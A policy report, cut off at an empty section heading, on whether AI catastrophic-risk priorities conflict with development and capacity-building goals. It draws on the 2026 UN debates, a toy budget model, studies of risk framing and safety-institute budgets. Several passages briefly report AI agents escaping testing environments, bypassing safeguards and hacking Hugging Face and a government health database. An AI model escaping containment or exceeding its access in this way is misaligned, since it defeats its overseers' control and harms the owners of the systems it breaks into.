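# Catastrophic-risk priorities and AI development priorities: whether they compete or support each other

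## The two agendas and what it would mean for them to conflict

Governments that negotiate over artificial intelligence (AI) pursue two broad aims. One is to prevent a catastrophe from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China. The other aim is to spread the benefits of AI, and the means to build and use it, to countries that still have little of either. Since 2023, diplomats, researchers and companies have argued over which aim should come first and whether work on one damages the other. "Development" here means economic and social development, including a country's own ability to build and use AI, not the engineering of models.

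The gap between the two aims was clear in September 2026, when national leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly's annual debate. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal signed by 22 leaders, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories warned that capable AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They asked for mandatory tests before release, independent evaluation and, in time, perhaps an international institution.

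Three days later Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, read out President Bola Tinubu's address. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he told the Assembly. The address, published by Premium Times as *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), has only two paragraphs on AI. Tinubu argued that whether an invention does good or harm depends on the purposes and judgement of the people who use it. He compared AI to a knife, which an assailant can use to kill and a surgeon to save a life, and said AI can likewise serve war, or health care, schools, farming and government. Much of the anxiety about AI, he said, reflects the distrust that countries have allowed to grow among themselves. He then listed what Nigeria is investing in, including broadband, digital public infrastructure, research institutions and technology firms, and invited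 the world to work with the country's young people.

The knife comparison fits deliberate misuse, but it fits accidents and loss of control badly, because a knife does nothing when nobody is holding it. There was recent evidence of these other dangers. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recounts that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) broke out of OpenAI's testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It adds that on the eve of Shettima's speech, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. "Paranoia" is a poor word for concern about such incidents. But Tinubu neither named nor rejected any safety proposal, and his complaint makes more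 sense as a refusal to let other people's fear set the terms on which Nigeria may have the technology.

He had treated climate change differently two paragraphs earlier in the same address, rejecting a "false choice" between development and climate action and asking for technology transfer, capacity building and finance so that poorer countries could have both. He did not make the same argument about AI. Other governments have, and much of the dispute is about whether they are right.

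### What each agenda asks for, and who presses it

Advocates of the safety agenda worry about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to very large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. They direct most of their demands at the companies that build frontier models and the governments with power over those companies. The Finnish and Norwegian signatories want companies to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a body that could verify compliance and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Some advocates go further and ask for pacing, which means deliberately slowing or staging frontier development so that safeguards can keep up. AI safety institutes, some of which now have "security" in their names,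 already do part of this work in several countries. These government bodies test advanced models and study their risks.

The agenda has backers well beyond the Nordic countries. Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that week that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety". France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The heads of two leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, attended and urged governments to cooperate. The best-known advocate among scientists is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. He argued in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that science cannot currently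 guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

The development agenda centres on capacity building, which means giving a country the skills, computing power, data, infrastructure and institutions to build, use, test and regulate AI. Its main advocates are governments of the Global South, the usual term in UN debates for developing countries. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their requests from the September debate. Bangladesh wanted technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo backed a UN fund for capacity building and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt. India said every nation has the right to develop its own models. Kashifu Inuwa, the head of Nigeria's information technology agency, made a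 milder case than his president. According to Vanguard's *UNGA 81* (2026), he asked leaders for a more inclusive approach, in which new technology expands what people can do without deepening existing inequalities.

The development agenda also includes a say in making the rules for AI. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive norms they had no adequate part in making. The Reuters account of her speech, in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), also gives two estimates of AI's economic benefits that are hard to reconcile. The World Bank has said that AI could let developing countries achieve a century's worth of development in a decade. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next ten years, or roughly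 0.4% a year. Both estimates are conditional. The World Bank's depends on better electricity supply, connectivity and skills, so it already assumes a good deal of capacity building.

Governments mostly do not divide into one camp that prioritizes catastrophic risk and another that prioritizes development. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, and South Africa's foreign minister then demanded in his speech that Africa have a stake in the rules. Pakistan took calls for pacing seriously while warning against gatekeeping, meaning control by a few states or companies over who may use or build advanced AI. Barbados co-hosted a summit on AI safety in November, where its prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted small states to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)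 reported that she also wanted every country to have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. According to a Chinese-language dispatch for the same agency by 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, she called safety and inclusion inseparable because a country that cannot understand or supervise AI systems cannot protect its people.

Finland reached a similar position from the opposite starting point. After the meeting in Barbados, its transport and communications ministry emphasized well-governed AI and more evenly shared benefits, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. The Finnish-Norwegian appeal also includes a clause against widening the gap in access between countries.

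A safety-first framing presents AI policy chiefly as a matter of preventing severe harm, and a development-first framing presents it chiefly as a matter of growth, access and capacity. It is safer to speak of framings than of camps, because one government can use both in a single speech. Not everyone who resists the safety agenda speaks for development in the Global South. For example, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed preemptive regulation because he distrusts governments with power over innovation, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

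### From Bletchley to Bridgetown

The main events fall within three years.

- November 2023, Bletchley Park: at the first AI safety summit 28 countries and the European Union, with the United States and China among them, agree on the need to work together on frontier AI, the UK government (2023) announces.
- March 2024, New York: the UN General Assembly adopts a resolution, which the United States drafted, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development.
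- May 2024, Seoul: ten countries and the EU sign a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU a ministerial statement, by the count in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).
- July 2024, New York: the General Assembly adopts a second resolution, which China drafted, on cooperation in AI capacity building.
- February 2025, Paris: France and India chair an "AI Action Summit" with a much broader programme than safety.
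- February 2026, New Delhi: India hosts the "AI Impact Summit", the first of the series in a developing country.
- July 2026, Geneva: the UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- September 2026, New York: Finland and Norway launch their appeal, the Security Council discusses frontier risk, and Nigeria objects to "paranoia".
- 9 November 2026, Paris: governments and AI companies pledge to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents, as reported by Teige (2026), in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*.
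- 23 November 2026, Bridgetown: Barbados and the UN host a special summit on AI safety, which ends with a call to action on both safety and capacity.

Most of the summit texts are declarations, which are joint political statements that create no legal duty. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states either. The summits' names moved from "safety" to "action" to "impact", and the word "safety" came back in Bridgetown. These changes should not be read as a swing back and forth between the two agendas, because the American resolution of March 2024 already had both safety and sustainable development in its title, and more governments have joined the discussions since. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

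### Zero-sum, trade-off, complements

People who say that the two agendas "conflict" can mean quite different things, and three terms from economics help to separate them.

A situation is zero-sum when one side or aim gains exactly what the other loses. In a speech of fixed length, for example, ten more minutes on loss of control leave ten fewer for broadband. In a trade-off, more of one thing also means less of another, but the gain and the loss need not be equal, so some divisions are better than others. Two things are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. Vaccines and refrigerators are complements because a clinic that needs to keep its vaccines cold gets little use from either without the other.

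Two things that complement each other can still compete for money. A clinic needs both vaccine doses and refrigerators to store them, but it buys them from one budget, so a pound spent on one is a pound less for the other, even though patients benefit from having both. Much of the argument over AI overlooks this. One speaker says that safety and development need each other, another says that they draw on the same scarce funds, and each thinks they have refuted the other, although both claims can be true.

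### A budget of ten

A small calculation makes this precise. Suppose a single authority has a budget of 10 and divides it between safety, s, and capacity, c, so that s + c = 10. Capacity produces the benefit, one unit of benefit for each unit spent. A catastrophe would destroy all of it. Let p(s) be the chance that no such catastrophe happens, which rises with spending on safety. The expected benefit is then

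V = p(s) × c = p(s) × (10 − s).

All the numbers that follow are inventions. Nobody has measured p, and their only purpose is to show how the answer depends on it.

In the first case, the chance of escaping catastrophe is p = 0.5 + 0.1s, where s is safety spending. The chance is 50% with no spending, and each unit of spending adds ten percentage points. In the second case, p = 0.8 + 0.02s, so the chance starts at 80% and each unit adds only two points.

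| Safety s | Capacity c | p, first case | V, first case | p, second case | V, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.80 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.60 | 5.40 | 0.82 | 7.38 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 5.63 | 0.85 | 6.38 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.90 | 5.40 | 0.88 | 5.28 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.90 | 4.50 |

In the first case, the expected benefit rises from 5.0 to about 5.6 when a quarter of the budget goes to safety, and then falls. At s = 5 it is back to 5.0, because the catastrophe is now impossible but half the capacity has gone to safety. In the second case, the first unit of safety lowers V from 8.0 to 7.38 and every further unit lowers it again, so the best choice is to spend nothing on safety.

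Moving the first 1% of the budget from capacity to safety cuts capacity by 1%, so the move is worthwhile only if it raises p by more than 1% of its starting value. It is worthwhile in the first case, where p rises by 2%, from 0.50 to 0.51, but not in the second, where p rises by only 0.25%, from 0.800 to 0.802.

Yet safety and capacity are complements in both cases. An extra unit of capacity is worth p, which grows with s, and an extra unit of safety is worth more when there is more capacity to protect. So even where safety and development do reinforce each other, that does not settle how much to spend on either. With a fixed budget, the split depends on how much safety spending reduces the risk.

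Whether safety spending is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the danger as well as on how large the danger is. Suppose p = 0.5 + 0.02s, so that catastrophe is as likely as not without safety spending, and spending barely reduces the risk. The first unit of safety then lowers V from 5.0 to 4.68, and it is rational to spend nothing. If instead p = 0.8 + 0.1s, the danger is smaller but spending reduces it more. The first unit raises V from 8.0 to 8.1, and it is rational to spend a tenth of the budget on safety. Safety-first and development-first advocates usually argue about how large the danger is, but a good part of their disagreement may be about how much spending would reduce it, and there is very little evidence on that.

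The best choice also depends on wealth. In the second case, a budget of 10 justifies no safety spending. If the budget is 50 instead, the best choice is to spend 5 on safety, which gives 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, against 40 with no safety spending. Safety spending is now worthwhile because the same protection costs no more and covers more wealth. By this reasoning, a rich government and a poor one could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to spend on safety.

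### What the budget calculation leaves out

In this calculation, capacity brings only benefits until a catastrophe occurs. In practice, AI systems already cause harm through discrimination, exclusion from services, surveillance, and errors in poorly supported languages. These are usually called present harms, and neither s nor c, as defined in the formula, includes them. A government that deploys a faulty welfare system has spent money on capacity that does more harm than good. Work to prevent such failures is safety work in the ordinary sense, but it does not change p.

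The calculation also assumes that all the money comes from one budget, but countries have separate budgets. If Norway funds the testing of frontier models, the money does not come out of Nigeria's broadband budget. When somebody else pays for a unit of safety, a country in the second case keeps its full capacity, and its expected benefit rises from 8.0 to 8.2. But every country would prefer that others pay, and if all of them wait, nobody will. Where the same donors finance both agendas, the assumption of a single budget is reasonable, and the agendas do compete for money.

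V is also a total, so it does not show who receives the benefit. A division of money that maximises V might leave most of the gain in the countries that already have it. The formula also leaves out time. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Geneva dialogue, reported a worry among developing countries that AI is moving so fast that those who fall behind may never catch up. If they are right, a two-year delay from pacing would deprive them of far more than two years' benefit, and budgets would not show that loss.

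The formula assumes that a single authority decides, weighing everybody's interests. Mottley complained in Bridgetown that small states often get no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them. A safety rule can also reduce a country's capacity without costing anyone money, by blocking its access to a model or a chip.

Finally, some spending serves both agendas. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Another team in a low-income country would build capacity and also limit the damage from a misbehaving frontier model. The more spending of this kind there is, the less we can learn from the example of a fixed budget of 10.

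### Where the two aims can meet

There is no general answer to whether safety and development conflict. The question has to be examined in each of the five areas where the two aims meet: attention, money and staff, testing, access, and rules. Each area requires different evidence.

Attention is the easiest to count. At the 2026 General Assembly debate, AI came up in 128 of 194 statements, up from five delegations four years earlier, and the UN found control, accountability and equitable access all prominent. Gill later put the number of leaders at 135. Growth on that scale leaves room for both subjects to gain, though we can't tell from it what leaders would have talked about without a summer of AI break-ins. A fall in coverage of present harms or capacity when talk of catastrophe rises would suggest conflict. The agendas support each other if both kinds of coverage rise together, and especially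 if people who read about one become more concerned about the other.

The two agendas would conflict over money and staff if resources moved from one to the other, for example if a foundation closed a digital-skills programme and opened one on frontier risk, or if a ministry moved its few machine-learning specialists from the health service to a safety institute. Concern about safety would support development if it led donors to fund AI capacity. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, and participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of the specialised processors that AI needs, so that every country has a basic level of computing power. These are proposals, and the evidence will be what governments and companies actually pay.

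Testing raises the question of what counts as a danger. The policy researcher Liz Orembo distinguishes model risk, which comes from what a model can do, from deployment risk, which comes from how people use it in a particular institution and society. A laboratory in London can look for model risk, but deployment risk may appear only when a clinic in Kano uses the model in Hausa. The UN's scientific panel found, in a brief released the day before the Bridgetown summit, that models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. If safety institutes spend their effort on dangerous capabilities and never test for such failures, the safety agenda has crowded out something that developing countries need. If their methods and trained staff turn out to serve both purposes, each agenda has made the other easier to pursue.

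*What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend its two most advanced models for everyone who was not an American national, days after their release. Such an order is a conflict between safety and development only to the extent that safety was the reason for it, since states also restrict technology for commercial and military advantage. Evidence of conflict would be a restriction that a government justifies by risk and that leaves the excluded country no way to qualify for access. Models that reach more countries because tests and safeguards made their release acceptable would be evidence that the two agendas support each other.

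Rules are the hardest area to judge, because either agenda can harm the other. Rich states may write safety rules that suit their own companies, and powerful states may invoke growth and sovereignty to avoid any rules. National capacity might also complicate agreement. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) discusses the fear, which it attributes to many observers, that national computing programmes and separate regulatory regimes make international coordination harder. Signs of conflict would include a government rejecting a safety commitment on development grounds, or negotiators dropping promises on capacity from a safety text. A sign of support would be a bargain like the one Tinubu asked for on climate, in which states accept duties they had earlier refused once they are given the means to carry them out. Guterres has asked member states to develop a multilateral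 framework for managing AI risks within a year, with support so that every country can put it into practice. Gill was careful to call it neither a treaty nor regulation, so its duties may be weak even if governments meet the deadline.

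## Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out concern for present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than a thousand people signed the letter, which cited the risk of humanity losing control of its civilisation. Researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms, objected. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023) that such worries had "sucked up the oxygen" and taken resources from urgent problems. As one example of these problems, they cited CNET, a news site that had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41.

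The letter's organisers had cited research by Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, who criticised the letter. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023).

The dispute grew in May 2023, when leading scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. They ranked the risk of extinction from AI, usually called existential risk and the extreme end of catastrophic risk, with pandemics and nuclear war. Earlier that month, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter had complained in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* (2023) that a focus on imagined dangers "does a disservice" to people whom AI harms today. In June the editors of *Nature* took up the argument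 and told readers to stop talking about a future doomsday, as the philosopher Huw Price recounts in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

Many critics also questioned the motives behind such talk. *Nature*'s editors thought that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms attract investment and weakened the case for regulating them. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International and Britain's Trades Union Congress, made a similar complaint to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In a letter quoted by Cantwell-Corn (2023) in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, they wrote that the summit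 was "overly focused" on remote risks from systems built by the same corporations that wanted to shape the rules. They wanted it to deal with people who had been fired by an algorithm or judged by a lender on their postcode.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) notes that Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff repeated the argument throughout 2025, naming the concentration of economic and computing power as the neglected problem. Bender made the argument again in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

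### How the crowding out is supposed to work

Most of these texts assert the effect without explaining it. The clearest account of a mechanism comes from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), and it has three steps:

1. People and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it.
2. If extinction becomes a global priority, it takes attention that would otherwise go to surveillance, biased decisions or the effects of AI on workers.
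3. Policy follows attention. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and laws designed with a superintelligence in mind may suit other problems badly.

Hardly anyone disputes that talk of catastrophe draws attention to extinction, but this doesn't show that it draws attention away from AI's present harms. It could instead draw attention away from football or inflation, and a person who starts worrying about one danger from AI may go on to read about others. Even if present harms did get less attention, officials might have their own reasons to deal with fraud and discrimination, whatever the newspapers are writing about.

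Calling talk of catastrophe a "distraction" also assumes that the danger is small. Richards and colleagues think extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, and they want it treated as a research topic rather than a global priority. Price replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. If he is right about AI, shifting some attention toward catastrophe would correct an imbalance. His principle doesn't determine how much attention is enough, though, and he agrees that present harms need attention too. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) likewise accepted the catastrophic risks and still wanted present harms discussed.

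The charge about motives is weaker than it looks. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the surge of investment in AI. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment and the fear. They add that frightening the public would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation, since frightened voters tend to want more of it. The paper does not come from a neutral party, as Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute. But its case is helped by people in the industry having used the distraction argument themselves, since a company can find either argument convenient, depending on which rules it wants to avoid. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Blaise Agüera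 y Arcas, the second author of the account above, is a vice-president at Google.

### Three experiments with newspaper headlines

The best test of the second step is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

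One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened.

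The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. By convention, a result counts as significant if P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some will look significant by luck, so they adjusted the P values upward.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
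|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
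| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The alarming headlines made existential harm seem more plausible. Most ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, and the rise in the first study was significant. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm. In the third study, people in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

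The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harm in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in the larger Study 3, where the unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. A true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is therefore unlikely. However, participants in Study 2 each rated only one statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Half the participants in Study 2 were also British and none in Study 3 were, so a small effect on British readers remains possible.

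A larger difficulty is that someone can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a minister with one free slot in the legislative timetable has to choose between them. The experiments show that fear of one AI danger does not displace fear of another in people who have just read five headlines. We can't infer from them what years of coverage would do, or how people choose when they have to. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

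Narayanan, who had co-written the complaint about oxygen, responded to the paper by saying publicly that he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument was wrong about individual opinion and also about the coalitions that lobby for policy, because the safety and ethics camps had each benefited from the other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

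### Searches, followers and laws

Evidence from outside the laboratory is messier. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a late 2023 analysis of five indicators: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics researchers, grants to their organisations, and the history of environmentalism. The analyst works in AI governance and leans toward the safety camp.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, even though it followed half a year of headlines about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues note that Governor Gavin Newsom of California later signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller ones. Newsom's decisions suggest that policy does not simply follow the most frightening story.

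The search data offer the critics slightly more support. Searches for existential risk had no detectable effect on searches for most topics related to present harms. But a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much searches usually vary) in searches for existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and 0.1 in searches for AI ethics. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, rose by 0.3. These estimates assume that no outside event drove both kinds of search, which is hard to believe because new AI products and lawsuits appeared every month that year. Searches for copyright also rose strongly over the whole period, so other forces outweighed any crowding out.

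Several ethics researchers gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction stories. This is poor evidence that their causes benefited, because journalists who wanted a critic of the extinction warnings went to these researchers. Bender and Whittaker may have become better known for disputing the warnings than for their findings on bias or surveillance. The grants also did not fall in 2023, but foundations often take months to decide, so a shift in their priorities might not have been visible yet. People have worried about both climate change and air pollution for decades, but we don't know how much attention air pollution would have received without concern about climate change.

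### Which risks move people to act

A message test avoids the problem of unlimited ratings by making people choose. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. They did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times.

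Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it puts existential risk last in every group. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, also a catastrophic risk, did moderately well, so people may care more about catastrophe in general than about extinction by AI in particular.

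This test does not measure crowding out, because it did not check whether reading about extinction made people less interested in jobs. It does make the second step less plausible for the general public, since a theme that moves so few people is unlikely to take up all their attention. Officials could still be distracted, and an opinion survey would not detect a change among a few hundred people in ministries. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public ranks an issue low, as it does AI, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that calculations about humanity's long-term survival appeal to powerful decision-makers because they look precise and neutral.

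The paper's authors want governments to guard against catastrophe, but they recommend campaigning on jobs and children. They hope that public anger over, say, chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to compulsory testing and independent audits, which would also help against catastrophic risks. Their strategy therefore depends on attention to present harms, whereas the original complaint was that talk of catastrophe crowds out such attention. They admit that the campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots.

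### Newsrooms, parliaments and summits

Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and it barely covers the development agenda. None of the six themes in the message test was about a country's lack of access to AI. An experiment with online panels also cannot measure what an editor in Lagos prints or which issues a ministry in Dhaka takes up.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language news articles on AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and 7.24% mentioned existential risks. The share mentioning existential risks was highest in Europe and the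 Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa, where 55.6% of articles mentioned societal risks, the highest share of any region. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly found that journalists stress tangible social harms more than academic papers on AI risk do.

So extinction did not dominate the news, least of all in Africa. But Allaham and colleagues report totals for nearly three years, and a test of crowding out would have to compare coverage of present harms before and after a burst of warnings. Their categories also blur the comparison, because they counted advice on building biological weapons as a content safety risk, which leaves part of catastrophic risk out of the 7.24%. They dropped the category for concentrated power, the problem Whittaker and Zuboff say is being neglected, because the language model was bad at recognising it. The sample also doesn't cover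 news in Arabic, French or Swahili.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines debates in 33 legislatures about AI and work. Lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what members said about threats, and fear of falling behind in the AI economy made up another 14.8%. The second figure is one of the few in this research that measure a development concern. Because the study covers only debates about work, it can't show whether talk of catastrophe is crowding out either concern in other debates.

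Summits offer the strongest case that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. At Bletchley, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness together. The British organisers replied that domestic law and existing international processes were better suited to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues defend the organisers by comparing the event to a climate summit, which nobody expects to deal with habitat loss. That defence works well enough for Britain, which has regulators who can investigate a biased hiring system. A government without such regulators depends more on international meetings for help, and loses more when catastrophic risks fill the agenda. Even a summit on bias might not have served such a government well. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*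 (2024) argues that neither the apocalyptic framing nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI could do in the Global South, and points to the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before today's chatbots existed.

Unlike Bletchley, the Paris and New Delhi summits did not put catastrophic risk ahead of present harms, but catastrophic risk returned to the top of the agenda after the break-ins of 2026. The experiments and news counts date from before the break-ins, when researchers could still treat loss of control as a future risk.

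## Whether frontier-risk work takes money and staff from capacity building

Critics of the 2023 open letter complained that talk of catastrophe took both attention and resources from urgent problems. The complaint about resources is stronger in one respect, because money and working time spent on one problem cannot be spent on another. It is also easier to check, because governments publish budgets. The published figures suggest that governments' frontier-risk work has taken little or no money from capacity building in developing countries. The demand on officials' time is a more serious worry, because small states have few officials.

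### The sums on each side

Britain and the United States both publish budgets for the bodies that test frontier models. The British science ministry set out its plans for the AI Security Institute up to 2030 (DSIT, 2025), and the finance ministry promised the institute more money a year later in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026). The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. NIST officials give CAISI's budget in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

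Spending on AI capacity in developing countries is harder to establish. Guterres surveyed it for the General Assembly in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) and found many recent announcements, several with no clear source of money. Total government aid at least sets an upper limit on what aid budgets contribute, and Knowledge4Policy's *OECD Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) gives the latest full-year total.

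| Purpose | Amount | Period | Source | Limits on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025/26 | DSIT | Planned budget for one year, then £60 million a year to 2029/30 |
| Extra money for the UK institute | £120 million | Announced October 2026 | HM Treasury | Number of years unclear |
| US CAISI | $11 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Gates and Szakal | Also pays for promoting American AI |
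| Proposed Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | No start date | United Nations | A target, with no publicly known pledges |
| AI fund for Africa | $60 billion | Announced 2025 | United Nations | An announcement, not spending |
| EU investment in AI | €200 billion | Announced 2025 | United Nations | An investment programme, not a yearly budget |
| All aid from the main donor governments | $174.3 billion | 2025 | Knowledge4Policy | Mostly for purposes other than AI |

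The table omits philanthropic spending on catastrophic AI risk because no official body adds it up and foundations classify their grants differently. It also omits total private investment in AI. As a rough indication of scale, Guterres said that $3 billion is less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, which puts that company's revenue above $300 billion. Revenue doesn't measure investment, but firms of that size can spend far more on AI than any safety institute can.

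Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the extra £120 million into $161 million. At that exchange rate, the British institute's £66 million is about $89 million, so the British and American institutes together cost roughly $100 million a year. If both closed and their whole budgets went to the Global Fund, it would take about 30 years to reach $3 billion.

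Even so, $100 million shared among 40 of the poorest countries would give each $2.5 million a year, enough to pay many engineers. But those countries have lost money only if they would otherwise have received it.

### A fund without pledges

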